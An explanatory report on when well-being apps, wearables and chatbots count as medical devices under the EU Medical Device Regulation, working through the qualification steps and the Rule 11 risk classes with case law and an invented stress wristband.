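# How the EU Medical Device Regulation applies to well-being software and devices

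## The regulation and the products it may cover

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) governs the safety and sale of medical devices in the European Union. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), as it is formally titled, has applied since 26 May 2021. It covers sticking plasters, contact lenses, pacemakers and hip replacements. It also covers software, such as an app that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating a disease.

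The MDR does not cover most of the apps and gadgets that people buy to feel calmer or sleep better. Well-being technology, meaning an app, wearable or other device sold to help people notice or improve their mood, stress, sleep or general mental state, is outside the regulation as long as its maker intends it only for well-being. Under Recital 19, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, software meant for "life-style and well-being purposes" is not a medical device. A well-being product can look identical to a medical device, since the same sensor, breathing exercise or chat window can serve either purpose. The difference lies mostly in what the maker says the product is for.

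### The products

*Beyond Mobile Apps* (Woodward, Kanjo et al., 2019) surveys technologies for mental well-being in research and on the market. Its market figures date from around the start of 2019, but the kinds of product it covers are still relevant.

Mood and meditation apps had the most users. Headspace and Calm offer guided meditation and relaxation, and Daylio is a mood diary. Together the three had 25 million downloads from Google's app store, while the next most popular apps had about 500,000 each. Their popularity had little to do with evidence that they worked. Calm was valued at 1 billion dollars although nobody had run a clinical trial of it. There were published studies of Headspace, including one that found a 14% fall in stress, but most were small and the longest followed people for thirty days. Moodpath, another mood tracker, was closer to a medical product because it gave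 users a mental health assessment after 14 days.

Under stress, the interval between heartbeats varies less and the skin cools and conducts electricity better, so a device worn on the arm can estimate stress from these signals without asking the wearer anything. One such device, Doppel, vibrates at a speed set by the wearer's heart rate. In a trial with 52 people who expected to give a speech, those wearing Doppel had lower skin conductance and reported less anxiety than the control group. But in a study of MoodWings, a research device with small moving wings, researchers set the wings moving when drivers in a simulator became stressed, and the drivers became more aware of their stress and then more stressed. A product with no medical claim can evidently still make someone feel worse.

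EEG headbands measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Woodward and colleagues describe a research headband that estimates stress from two kinds of brain wave, including alpha waves, which weaken under stress, and then switches on two small massage motors. Three of the four people who tried it became less stressed, but that is too small a sample to support much of a conclusion.

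The regulation may also cover therapy apps and chatbots. Woebot and Wysa hold text conversations meant to improve the user's mood. PTSD Coach teaches people with post-traumatic stress disorder to track and cope with their symptoms. In a small trial with US veterans, symptoms fell in seven of the ten who used it with their doctors' support and in three of the ten who used it alone. FOCUS, an app for people with schizophrenia, asks about mood and symptoms several times a day and suggests ways to cope.

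The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) lists examples of software that counts as a medical device. One is software that aids the treatment of schizophrenia through daily surveys and personalised interventions, which is similar to the FOCUS app. The same document gives fitness apps as an example of software the regulation does not cover.

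### What the MDR replaced, and why

Before the MDR, the EU regulated devices through three directives: one from 1990 on powered implants such as pacemakers, one from 1993 on most other devices, and one from 1998 on laboratory tests of blood and other samples. The MDR replaced the first two, and a companion regulation replaced the third. The change from directive to regulation matters because a directive sets objectives that each member state writes into its own law, with some leeway, whereas a regulation applies directly in every member state, as Granlund, Mikkonen and Stirbu (2021) explain in *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment*.

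The directives already relied on notified bodies. These are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that a member state designates to audit manufacturers and issue certificates. With a certificate, the maker of a riskier device could apply the CE marking and sell the device across the Union. The marking is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the applicable EU law.

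A scandal at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made the weakness of this arrangement widely known. For several years PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone that its notified body had approved. Hundreds of thousands of women received these implants, and in December 2011 the French government advised 30,000 women to have theirs removed.

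Insurance Journal (2012) examined the oversight of PIP. The notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, audited PIP's manufacturing process once a year, on dates announced weeks ahead, and relied on PIP to report any change of material. PIP's founder told police that the company had hidden its purchase records. Two French laboratories had tested the implants, one of them only for mechanical strength. The agency that accredited the laboratories said it could not guarantee their results. France's regulator said that the manufacturer was responsible and that attention should turn to TÜV. In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration had posted a warning letter about PIP on its website, and the French regulator could not say whether anyone there had read it.

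The PIP fraud may be weak evidence of flaws in the legal framework, since heavier paperwork might not have stopped a company that was already hiding documents. Unannounced visits would have had a better chance, but notified bodies under the directives differed widely in how they used them. This inconsistency was the deeper problem, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had begun work on a reform before the scandal broke. There were 70 to 80 notified bodies, some with only one or two employees, and a 2011 review in the *European Heart Journal* found that manufacturers could shop around for the most accommodating one. The system's selling point was its speed. In a 2010 survey of manufacturers, high-risk devices took an average of 11 months to reach the European market and 54 months to reach the American one.

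The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) lists certain metal-on-metal hip joints and surgical meshes as failures alongside the PIP implants, and attributes the problems to thin clinical data, weak oversight of notified bodies and poor coordination between member states. Some reforms came before the 2017 Regulation. Under a 2012 action plan, the Commission and national authorities ran 25 joint assessments of notified bodies in 23 countries. These were voluntary at first, and a 2013 regulation made them compulsory.

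The EU legislators nevertheless kept the basic design of the old system, which they saw as badly supervised but not fundamentally flawed. Independent bodies still certify devices, but the rules for designating those bodies are stricter, and manufacturers face heavier demands for evidence and follow-up after sale. Stand-alone medical apps must meet these requirements too, although Granlund and colleagues, drawing on their experience in the industry, argue that the requirements were clearly written with physical devices in mind.

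### Who does what

The manufacturer has most of the duties under the MDR. Article 10 requires it to design the device to meet the law, run risk and quality management systems, carry out a clinical evaluation (a planned and continuing assessment of the clinical data on the device), keep technical documentation, and monitor how the device performs after sale. It signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking itself. It must keep the documents for at least ten years after selling the last device. A manufacturer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, who is liable for defective devices alongside the manufacturer if the manufacturer breaks the rules.

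Notified bodies assess medium-risk and high-risk devices. According to the European Commission, 51 bodies were designated under the MDR in October 2025, and 12 applications were pending. Manufacturers generally assess devices in the lowest risk class themselves.

Each member state has a competent authority, the national regulator that polices the market. It can demand documents and samples, inspect premises with or without notice, and order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a device. Member states also decide, case by case, whether a borderline product is a medical device, and they set the penalties. For a well-being product, the competent authority matters most, because a maker who believes the MDR does not apply will never approach a notified body.

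The Commission can issue detailed implementing rules and decide for the whole Union whether a product or group of products falls under the MDR. It also proposes changes to the law. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, outlines the Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the MDR.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) brings together the national authorities. Member states appoint its members for three-year terms, and a Commission representative chairs it without a vote. The group seeks consensus and otherwise decides by majority. It mainly produces guidance, and has so far published more than 100 documents on questions that the regulation's articles leave open. One of them, from June 2025, covers apps on online platforms. In 2019, any developer could publish a mental health app in the big app stores without anyone checking whether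 it had been scientifically evaluated. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* (2025), reads the new document as bringing the stores themselves under device law.

Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) is not law. The European Commission's *Guidance* page describes the documents as a non-binding common understanding of how to apply the MDR, and the MDCG's software guidance adds that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret EU law bindingly. In practice, the documents have more influence than their legal status suggests. The Danish Medicines Agency wrote in *Guidance from the European Commission on medical devices* that authorities expected companies to comply with the guidance under the old directives. Granlund and colleagues report that notified bodies had largely adopted an earlier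 set of non-binding guides, so manufacturers had to follow those too. A company may depart from MDCG guidance if it has a better reading of the law, but it will then have to persuade the people who wrote or use the guidance.

### A common mistake about scope

Woodward and colleagues were wrong in two ways when they wrote that the MDR would require "all digital health technologies to pass a conformity assessment" by 2020, a claim readers still encounter. A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows, alone or with a notified body, that a device meets the MDR.

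The MDR was originally due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The survey's description of the MDR's scope was already wrong when it was published. Recital 19 was in the text that the EU adopted in 2017, two years earlier, and only devices within the MDR need a conformity assessment under it. Annex XVI makes one exception to the rule that a device needs a medical purpose. It lists some groups of products without one, such as dermal fillers, because they resemble medical devices in how they work and in their risks. Meditation apps and mood diaries are not on that list. A meditation app on sale today has probably not been through a safety check under device law, although the survey's sentence could suggest that it has. A CE marking does not prove that a product has passed such a check, since toasters, toys and mobile phones carry the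 marking under other EU laws.

### One wristband, three claims

An invented product makes the rest easier to follow. Picture a wristband that costs 60 euros. One sensor reads the wearer's pulse, another measures skin conductance, and an app on the phone turns the two signals into an estimate of the wearer's mental state. The maker is considering three ways to sell it:

- Claim A: "helps you notice stress and relax".
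- Claim B: "detects signs of depression".
- Claim C: "treats depression and adapts the therapy to what it detects".

Claim A is about well-being, claim B is about detecting a named disorder, and claim C is about treating that disorder. The sensors are the same in all three cases, and the software for A and B could be nearly the same, perhaps with a different label on the screen. But the maker's legal position is very different in each case.

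The maker first settles whether the product is a medical device (qualification) and, if it is, places it in a risk class (classification). The class determines which conformity assessment procedure applies and whether a notified body takes part. The maker then meets the safety and performance requirements, gathers the clinical evidence, compiles the documentation and goes through the assessment. Only then does the maker sign the declaration, affix the CE marking, register the device and start selling it. Surveillance continues for as long as the product is on the market. Every step depends on the intended purpose, which the EU defines as the use for which a device is intended according to the label, the instructions, the sales material and the clinical evaluation. Qualification depends on whether that use is medical, the class of most software depends on it, and the clinical evidence has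 to show that the device achieves it. Article 7 of the MDR also forbids the maker to suggest uses beyond the one that was assessed. If the maker launches the wristband under claim A and later advertises that it detects depression, the advertisement alone can change the intended purpose, and the maker then has to go back to qualification.

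## When well-being software becomes a medical device

The wristband's legal position depends on how Article 2(1) of the MDR defines a medical device. Almost any article can be one, including an instrument, an implant or a piece of software, if its manufacturer intends people to use it for at least one of four "specific medical purposes":

- "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease";
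- diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating an injury or disability, or compensating for it;
- investigating, replacing or modifying the anatomy, or "a physiological or pathological process or state";
- providing information by examining samples from the body, such as blood or tissue.

The article also covers products for controlling or supporting conception and products for cleaning or sterilising devices. To exclude medicines, it requires that a device not achieve its main effect by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, a condition that software meets.

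Article 2(1) does not mention mental illness, but the authorities treat mental disorders as diseases. The Medical Device Coordination Group lists software for depression, schizophrenia, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders as examples of medical devices.

Under Recital 19, well-being software is not a medical device, and neither is general-purpose software such as a spreadsheet, even when a hospital uses it. Recitals help to interpret the articles but are not binding by themselves, and the EU legislators did not define well-being. Recital 19 also covers only software, so it supports the view that the wristband's app is not a medical device but does not settle the status of the sensors.

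### The five decision steps

The MDCG's software guidance turns the definition into five questions, which the European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?* shows as a one-page flow chart. *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (Sobande, 2025) found that the June 2025 revision made useful clarifications but no substantive changes.

1. Is the product software, meaning a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data? An app passes whether it runs on a phone, inside the wristband or in the cloud. Other products leave the guidance here but may still be medical devices.
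2. Is it an Annex XVI product, an accessory to a medical device, or software that drives or influences a hardware medical device? If so, the MDR already covers it on that ground.
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, transmit or losslessly compress them, or run a simple search? If not, it is outside the MDR.
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients? Software that only pools population data, or that sets out a generic treatment pathway for no one in particular, is outside.
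5. Does the maker intend it for a purpose in the definition of a medical device?

The first four steps exclude archives, message services and epidemiological databases, but few well-being products. Almost any app that calculates a stress or mood score reaches the fifth step.

MDCG's *Juhised tarkvara kvalifitseerimiseks ja liigitamiseks* (2025), the Estonian regulator's translation of the revised guidance, lists well-being and sports apps with invoicing, e-mail and word processing as software without a medical purpose. The 2019 version did not mention such apps.

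Under the guidance, whether software is a medical device does not depend on the risk that it will harm a patient, a user or anyone else, even through a malfunction. MoodWings, the research device that made drivers in a simulator more stressed, would not become a medical device for that reason. A depression questionnaire that could hardly hurt anybody is a medical device if its maker offers it for assessing depression. Risk matters afterwards, when the maker works out the device's class. This makes the test fairly predictable, since a maker knows what it intends before it knows what might go wrong. The drawback is that the MDR does not cover a harmful well-being product unless the product belongs to one of the Annex XVI groups.

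### "A physiological or pathological process or state"

The third purpose in the definition causes most of the difficulty for well-being products. Pulse and sweating are physiological processes. The Johner Institute's *Physiological processes*, a consultancy's comparison of medical reference works, lists pulse, breathing and the workings of the brain among the vital ones. Stress is a state of the body as well as a feeling, and the wristband estimates it from pulse and skin conductance. Read literally, the definition would therefore make the wristband a medical device even under claim A. A chest strap that shows a runner's heart rate would be one too.

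The MDR made this literal reading easier. The old directive's definition, which the Court of Justice reproduced in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), covered the investigation of "a physiological process" but did not mention states, so a maker could have argued that stress is a state and not a process. The MDR covers states too, so that argument no longer works. The MDR also added prediction and prognosis to the purposes relating to disease.

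Some official descriptions are broader still. *Software*, by the Finnish regulator Fimea, describes software as a medical device when people use it to obtain information for monitoring a "state of health", among other things. That description would cover most fitness trackers. Fimea adds that manufacturers need to assess nearly every product individually.

The literal reading cannot be right for software, because recital 19 would then exclude almost nothing. The words "specific medical purposes" at the head of the list also count against that reading, though less strongly than they seem to. They could be a label for everything in the list, which would make investigating a physiological state medical by definition, or they could add a condition, so that only an investigation with a medical aim counts. The Court of Justice had already adopted that condition under the old directive, even though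 that directive did not contain the phrase.

### What the Court of Justice has settled

The case was Brain Products v BioSemi (C-219/11), decided in 2012. BioSemi, a Dutch company, made ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), researchers used it to study cognition, and BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. Brain Products, a German company, argued that it was still a medical device. Recording brain signals investigates a physiological process, and the directive did not expressly require the investigation to be medical.

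The Court ruled that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported a warning that a literal reading of the directive would have turned toothbrushes and false nails into medical devices. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* summarises a more technical argument from the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules. Under the directive, a device could be certified only if its risks were acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. A research instrument has no patients to benefit, so a literal reading would have kept it off the market.

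Brain Products is relevant to the wristband because it concerned hardware, which recital 19 does not cover. Under the ruling, sensors that only measure pulse and skin conductance need no certificate as long as the maker's purpose is not medical.

In Snitem (C-329/16), decided in 2017, France's highest administrative court asked whether software that helps doctors prescribe could be a medical device, and the Court of Justice answered that it could. The software used an individual patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2018) describes two conditions that must both be met, one concerning the software's objective and the other the resulting action. The objective must be medical, and use in a medical setting is not enough to make it so. The software does not have to act directly in or on the human body. An app can therefore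 fall under the MDR even if it only provides information.

Both rulings interpreted the old directive, but in 2026 the Court applied similar reasoning to the MDR in Diagramm Halbach (C-427/24), a case about blank wristbands that hospitals use to identify patients. The maker had marketed them as contributing to patient safety, and a German association that polices unfair competition argued, by analogy with Snitem, that they were medical devices. The Court rejected this argument because, as Osborne Clarke reports, the wristbands came unprinted and processed no patient data.

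Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* draws a two-part test from the ruling: the maker must intend a medical purpose, and the product must objectively perform a medical function. On the second part, Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device?* explains that promotional statements alone are not enough to make a product a medical device.

A bracelet with no sensor or software that is advertised as a cure for depression may fail this second, objective condition, and consumer law would then have to deal with it. A depression detector should not fall outside the Regulation in the same way merely because it is inaccurate, since that would exempt the worst products from rules meant to cover them. Its software analyses the wearer's data and reports a sign of illness, which is a medical function even when the report is wrong.

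### Claims A, B and C

The first four steps have the same answers for the invented wristband under all three claims. Its app is software, is not an accessory to another medical device, and belongs to no Annex XVI group. The app does more than store the band's two signals, because it calculates an estimate from them, and it does so for the person wearing the band. The MDCG accepts that medical software may have lay users, so a maker would have only a weak argument that a healthy wearer is not a patient.

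Claim A, "helps you notice stress and relax", stops at the fifth step. Everyday stress is not a disease and relaxation is not a treatment, so the product is for well-being and the MDR does not apply. But the list of medical purposes includes preventing disease. If the maker writes that the wristband lowers the risk of heart disease by reducing stress, it has arguably claimed to prevent an illness. The MDCG treats a product that analyses arterial stiffness to prevent illness as one that provides information for diagnosis. The word "anxiety" also carries a risk, because it can mean nervousness before an exam or a disorder that a psychiatrist treats.

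Claim B, "detects signs of depression", passes the fifth step, even if the maker argues that the word "signs" leaves diagnosis to a doctor. The MDCG gives as an example of a medical device a smartwatch app that alerts the wearer to an irregular heartbeat in order to detect arrhythmia, even though the app does not treat the arrhythmia and a doctor still has to confirm it. Under claim B, the wristband does the same for depression. The maker can also no longer rely on Brain Products for the sensors, because it now intends them to supply data for a medical purpose.

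Claim C, "treats depression and adapts the therapy to what it detects", clearly makes the software a medical device. The MDCG's examples of medical device software include software that assesses, monitors and manages depression by asking patients about their mood and selecting exercises and videos based on their answers. Claim C closely matches that example, although the software gets its data from a pulse sensor instead of a questionnaire.

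The maker might also sell one app with a free stress tracker under claim A and a paid depression detector under claim B. The guidance allows it to divide the app into modules. Only the module with a medical purpose then has to comply, but the maker must define the boundary between modules, tell users which parts are a medical device, and show that the whole combination is safe. If the depression module needs the stress tracker's screen or data to work, the maker has to assess those too. A software update can also turn an ordinary app into a medical device by adding a new function.

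### Cases near the border

A sleep score does not usually make a watch or app a medical device. A watch that combines movement and pulse into a number out of 100 does investigate a physiological state, but after Brain Products this is not enough. British regulators took a similar view in older guidance, *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*, under which monitoring general fitness, health and well-being is not usually a medical purpose. The position can change if the same watch sends even one notification of possible sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night, or if the app offers a programme to treat insomnia.

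A mood diary that only saves entries and shows them again is not a medical device, because the third step of the test excludes software that only stores data. A diary that also draws a trend line does more than store data, but it still has no medical purpose if the maker presents it as a way to reflect on the week. An app with a mental health assessment, such as Moodpath, is a medical device if it tells people whether their answers suggest depression, even if the user typed in all the data. A diary does not become a medical device when a psychotherapist asks a client to keep one, because the maker, not the therapist, sets its intended purpose.

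"Burnout risk" is harder to classify. Two national regulators could reasonably disagree, because the World Health Organization classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon and not as a disease, but doctors in Sweden diagnose a related condition, exhaustion disorder, and the symptoms of burnout overlap with those of depression. The outcome may depend on the rest of the sales text. Advice to take a break would bring the score close to claim A, whereas advice to see a doctor before becoming ill would bring it close to prediction of disease.

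If an employer buys the software and receives only department averages, the software pools data about a population and probably fails the fourth step. If the employer receives a score for each worker, it is not obvious that the software operates for the worker's benefit, and the guidance does not settle the point.

Software that detects dementia from a person's voice is an easy case to classify. The MDCG gives the example of a software extension that adds dementia detection to a voice recording system already sold for non-medical use. The extension is a medical device, and its maker cannot avoid the MDR by pointing to the recorder's non-medical purpose. According to Medical Device Network, the US company Linus Health obtained MDR certification for a tool that screens for cognitive impairment and assesses the risk of developing dementia. The tool screens for impairment by analysing how a person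 draws a clock, using more than 50 measurements of the drawing.

The largest gap in the MDR's coverage concerns general-purpose chatbots used for therapy. Someone may talk to one about their depression every night and regard it as their therapist, but the MDR still treats it as general-purpose software because the test is what the manufacturer intends, not what the user does. This holds however many people use it this way and whatever harm it might do them. If the provider advertises the chatbot as help for depression, or fills its website with stories of users who recovered from panic disorder, that is evidence of a medical purpose. Another company that builds a therapy app on the same chatbot and sells it as treatment is the manufacturer of a medical device, even though the underlying model is not one.

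A provider that trains its chatbot to conduct therapy-like conversations but does not say so publicly falls between these cases. Product design is not among the materials that define the intended purpose. A regulator could try to use the objective half of the two-part Diagramm Halbach test, but a function without a stated purpose satisfies only that half. According to Sidley, the application of these rules to AI-enabled tools is still developing.

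### Why a disclaimer fails

Many well-being apps carry a disclaimer such as "this app is not a medical device and does not diagnose any condition". The disclaimer is useful if it is true, but it does not override the maker's other claims, because the intended purpose includes what the maker states in advertising and other sales material as well as on the label. If the maker denies any medical purpose in the wristband's terms of use but promises in a video advertisement to "catch depression early", a regulator will weigh the two statements together. A buyer will have seen the video but is unlikely to have read the terms. The regulator can also look at the app's name, its app-store description and the text on the screen. If the app displays "your pattern resembles depression", the maker has made claim B, whatever is in the small print.

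A product that by its very nature serves only medical purposes might be a medical device even if its maker never describes it as one. The Advocate General took this view in Brain Products, but the Court's ruling did not depend on it because ActiveTwo had a genuine research use. Commentators quoted by Hospital Pharmacy Europe said at the time that nobody knew how courts would treat a maker who concealed an obviously medical purpose, and Diagramm Halbach does not clearly resolve this. The question hardly arises for most well-being products, because a stress tracker or a meditation app has a non-medical use.

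Article 7 of the MDR governs what a maker may claim once a product is a medical device. It prohibits text, names, trademarks, pictures and other signs that may mislead users about what a device is for, how safe it is or how well it performs. A maker may not:

- ascribe to the device functions or properties that it lacks;
- create a false impression about diagnosis or treatment;
- keep quiet about a likely risk of using the device as intended;
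- suggest uses outside the purpose that the conformity assessment covered.

The fourth prohibition matters most to a company that adds claims over time. If the maker obtains certification for claim B and then runs an advertisement in which a woman puts on the wristband and recovers from depression, the advertisement makes claim C, which nobody has assessed. The MDCG adds that clinical evidence must support every claim about a medical purpose. Without that evidence, the maker may not affix the CE marking for a medical device or make the claim.

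Article 7 does not apply to products outside the MDR, so if a maker stays with claim A, other laws govern any exaggerated promises about relaxation. If its advertising starts making claim B, it is selling a medical device without the required assessment, which is a more serious breach than a misleading advertisement. Makers therefore have good reason to write down their reasoning early. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the guidance, advises companies to document the decision even when they conclude that their product is not a medical device, so that they can answer a regulator's questions.

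### Brain stimulators without a medical purpose

One product group in Annex XVI is equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields through the skull to change brain cell activity. Headsets for better concentration, gaming or relaxation can fall into this group even though their makers claim no medical benefit. An EEG headband is not in the group because it only reads the brain's signals. The research headband with massage motors that Woodward and colleagues described is also excluded, because vibration is not a current or a field.

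Recital 12 of the EU Medical Device Regulation calls for the Commission to adopt common specifications for the Annex XVI groups. These are binding technical requirements that must cover at least risk management and, where necessary, the clinical evaluation of safety. The Commission adopted them in Implementing Regulation 2022/2346. The maker of a concentration headset has to show that the headset is safe and performs as described, but not that it benefits health. If the maker also sells the headset for treating depression, it has to meet the requirements for devices with a medical purpose as well.

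Implementing Regulation 2022/2347 then placed these stimulators in class III, the highest risk class. Brain stimulation researchers objected that this overstated the danger, and feared it would make equipment for research and treatment harder to obtain. The Commission gave the same class to all their techniques, which range from weak currents, whose usual side effects are tingling and headache, to strong magnetic pulses, which can in rare cases trigger a seizure.

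Oddly, a headset for treating depression can be in a lower class than a similar one for playing video games, because the general rule for devices that deliver energy to the body normally puts the medical headset in class IIa or IIb. There is still a case for strict rules on non-medical headsets, because a healthy person gains no medical benefit to set against the risk and often uses the headset at home without supervision. That case is stronger for magnetic pulses than for weak currents, and a separate class for each technique would have answered much of the criticism.

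### The British guidance on mental health technology

The MDR applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has written guidance specifically for mental health products, whereas the MDCG includes mental health examples in its guidance on all medical software. Under the MHRA's *Digital mental health technology* (2025), whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose (for example, supporting well-being or aiding the treatment of a mental health condition) and its functionality, meaning how it works. The MHRA regulates a product as a medical device only if its purpose is medical and its functionality is complex.

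The wristband would be treated the same way in the EU and the UK. Claim A fails the purpose test, while Claims B and C pass it, and software that infers depression from pulse and skin conductance is hard to describe as simple.

An app that shows every user the same educational pages about depression would probably be outside both systems. Its functionality is likely to be too simple under the British approach, and under the MDCG's steps it does nothing for an individual patient. Results could differ for a short questionnaire that adds up ten answers and reports a depression score. The MDCG gives software that scores depression from a patient's reported symptoms as an example of a medical device, and it sets no minimum level of complexity beyond the third step. A British maker, however, could argue that adding up ten numbers is not complex.

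## Risk classes for software under Rule 11

Once a product counts as a medical device, its maker must place it in one of four classes: I (lowest risk), IIa, IIb or III. For software, the most important boundary is between class I and class IIa, because the maker needs a notified body from class IIa upwards. The invented wristband has no class under claim A, because only medical devices have one. A maker who advertises a stress tracker as a "class I device" has claimed a medical purpose, perhaps without meaning to.

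The classification rules are in Annex VIII of the MDR. Several rules for powered devices deal with energy or substances that pass between a machine and a body. Software usually does harm indirectly, as the Medical Device Coordination Group explains, when somebody acts on information that is wrong, incomplete or late. The EU legislators wrote Rule 11 for this kind of harm, following the work of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world.

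### The three parts of the rule

Under the first part of Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

Under Rule 11, the higher classes apply when a decision "may cause" the harm, which is true of almost any medical decision. The MDCG reads the phrase more narrowly, applying these classes when a decision based on incorrect information is "reasonably likely" to have such an impact.

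The second part of Rule 11 also puts software that monitors physiological processes in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. The MDCG counts heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and brain function as vital signs. Software that monitors them continuously in intensive care is in class IIb, while software that reads them at home or in a routine check-up is in class IIa.

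The third part is a single sentence that puts all other software in class I.

### Seriousness of the illness and weight of the information

The MDCG offers a table, adapted from a 2014 IMDRF framework, for the first part of the rule. It classifies software by the patient's condition and by how much the software's information matters to the medical decision.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
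|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT companies, reproduces the IMDRF's definitions of driving and informing clinical management. Software drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, for example by picking up early signs of a disease. It informs clinical management if its output triggers no immediate or near-term action, for example when it sets out the available treatments.

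The MDCG's examples show how the table works. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images is in class III, because stroke is critical and the software makes the diagnosis. An app that detects abnormal heartbeats and alerts a doctor is in class IIb, because it only guides the doctor towards a diagnosis. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a cancer patient is in class IIa.

Software that scores depression from a patient's reported symptoms is in class IIb, one class above the chemotherapy software, even though cancer is the graver illness in the MDCG's own scheme. This is because the MDCG treats the depression score as a diagnosis, whereas an oncologist still chooses from the chemotherapy software's ranked list. Makers can therefore get a lower class by leaving the final decision to a doctor, or merely by describing their product that way.

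Class I does not appear in the table because the first part of Rule 11 assigns no class lower than IIa. The MDCG therefore put the two lowest of the IMDRF's four software categories together in class IIa. It offers the table only as an illustration and warns that a change in a product's purpose or setting can change its class.

### Rules that can override Rule 11

A maker must check the other classification rules in Annex VIII as well as Rule 11. Under implementing rule 3.5, which covers how to apply those rules, the strictest applicable rule or part of a rule decides the class.

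Under implementing rule 3.3, software that merely drives or influences a device takes that device's class, and software that is independent of any device is classified on its own. Some software controls a device and also has a purpose of its own. The MDCG classifies such software by that purpose, but never below the class of the device it controls. In one of its examples, a program controls a class IIa laser scanner and analyses the images for melanoma. The program is in class III because it is used to diagnose cancer.

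Rule 22 puts a powered therapeutic device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. A typical example is a closed-loop system, such as an automated defibrillator, which measures, decides, treats and measures again without human involvement. The MDR counts software as a powered device, so a mental health app that provides therapy can fall under the same rule.

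### The classes of claims B and C

Claim B, "detects signs of depression", is closest to the MDCG's example of depression-scoring software, which points to class IIb. The wristband uses pulse and skin conductance instead of reported symptoms, but the rule depends on what the information is for, and both products provide it to help recognise depression.

The maker can argue for class IIa. If the app only picks up early signs and sends the wearer to a doctor, it fits the IMDRF's definition of driving clinical management, for which the table gives class IIa in a serious condition. The word "signs" in the claim supports this reading. But nobody checks the result before the wearer sees it. Someone with depression whom the app reassures may put off seeking help for months, and Rule 11 is concerned with wrong decisions of this kind. A notified body could reasonably insist on class IIb, and a careful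 maker would plan for it. If the maker added a warning of suicide risk, the condition would be hard to describe as anything less than critical, and class III could apply.

The second part of Rule 11 does not change the class here. It puts software that reads a pulse at home for a medical purpose in class IIa, but under implementing rule 3.5 the higher class from the first part applies.

The MDCG guidance has an example that almost exactly matches claim C, "treats depression and adapts the therapy to what it detects". The example is cognitive therapy software that adapts its treatment of depression to its own diagnostic feedback, which the guidance places in class III under Rule 22. If a specialist instead reviews the software's results and chooses the therapy, the software falls two classes, to IIa.

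The class of a therapy app depends largely on what counts as a diagnostic function. The MDCG gives no class to its example of software that picks depression exercises from questionnaire answers. If the questionnaires are diagnostic, Rule 22 seems to apply, which would put an ordinary personalised therapy app in class III with the defibrillator. A maker could answer that a mood questionnaire that only reorders a list of videos does not "significantly" determine anyone's treatment. Neither position is unreasonable, and the difference in class matters a great deal to a small company.

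The wristband's maker could avoid Rule 22 by selling a fixed programme of exercises that never reacts to the sensors. Under the MDCG's table, the software would still be in class IIb because it treats a serious condition, though some consultants would dispute that classification.

### Why so little software is in class I

According to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, Rule 11 as it now stands leaves virtually no medical device software in class I. The first part of the rule is so broad because nearly every medical app provides information that bears on a diagnosis or treatment. The MDCG goes further. It considers this true of all medical device software and so applies the first part to all software with a medical purpose, which leaves hardly anything for the third part to cover. *Deciphering Rule 11*, a comment on the 2019 guidance by the law firm Bristows, already found it unclear which software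 remained there. In a passage quoted by the Johner Institute, EK-Med, a forum of German notified bodies, had predicted higher classes "especially for apps", more work for notified bodies and more clinical trials.

The MDCG gives two examples of class I software. One is an app that helps a woman conceive. She enters her temperature and cycle, and a red, green or yellow light shows whether she is fertile that day. The other, added in 2025, turns symbols that a person selects into speech, for people who have difficulty speaking because of cerebral palsy, autism or another condition. If the maker sold the same fertility app for contraception, Rule 15 would put it in class IIb, two classes higher.

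Consultants disagree about how far these examples reach. The Johner Institute, writing with the regulatory specialists Oliver Hilgers and Stefan Bolleininger, argues that software escapes the first part of the rule in three situations:

- its information serves some other kind of decision;
- nobody is meant to base a decision on the information;
- the software provides no information at all.

They do not extend this to software that transfers a doctor's task to the patient, such as an app that picks a medicine and dose from the user's symptoms. In its own commentary on Rule 11, the institute also says that a preventive purpose can justify class I, and gives the example of a heart-training app that recommends workouts.

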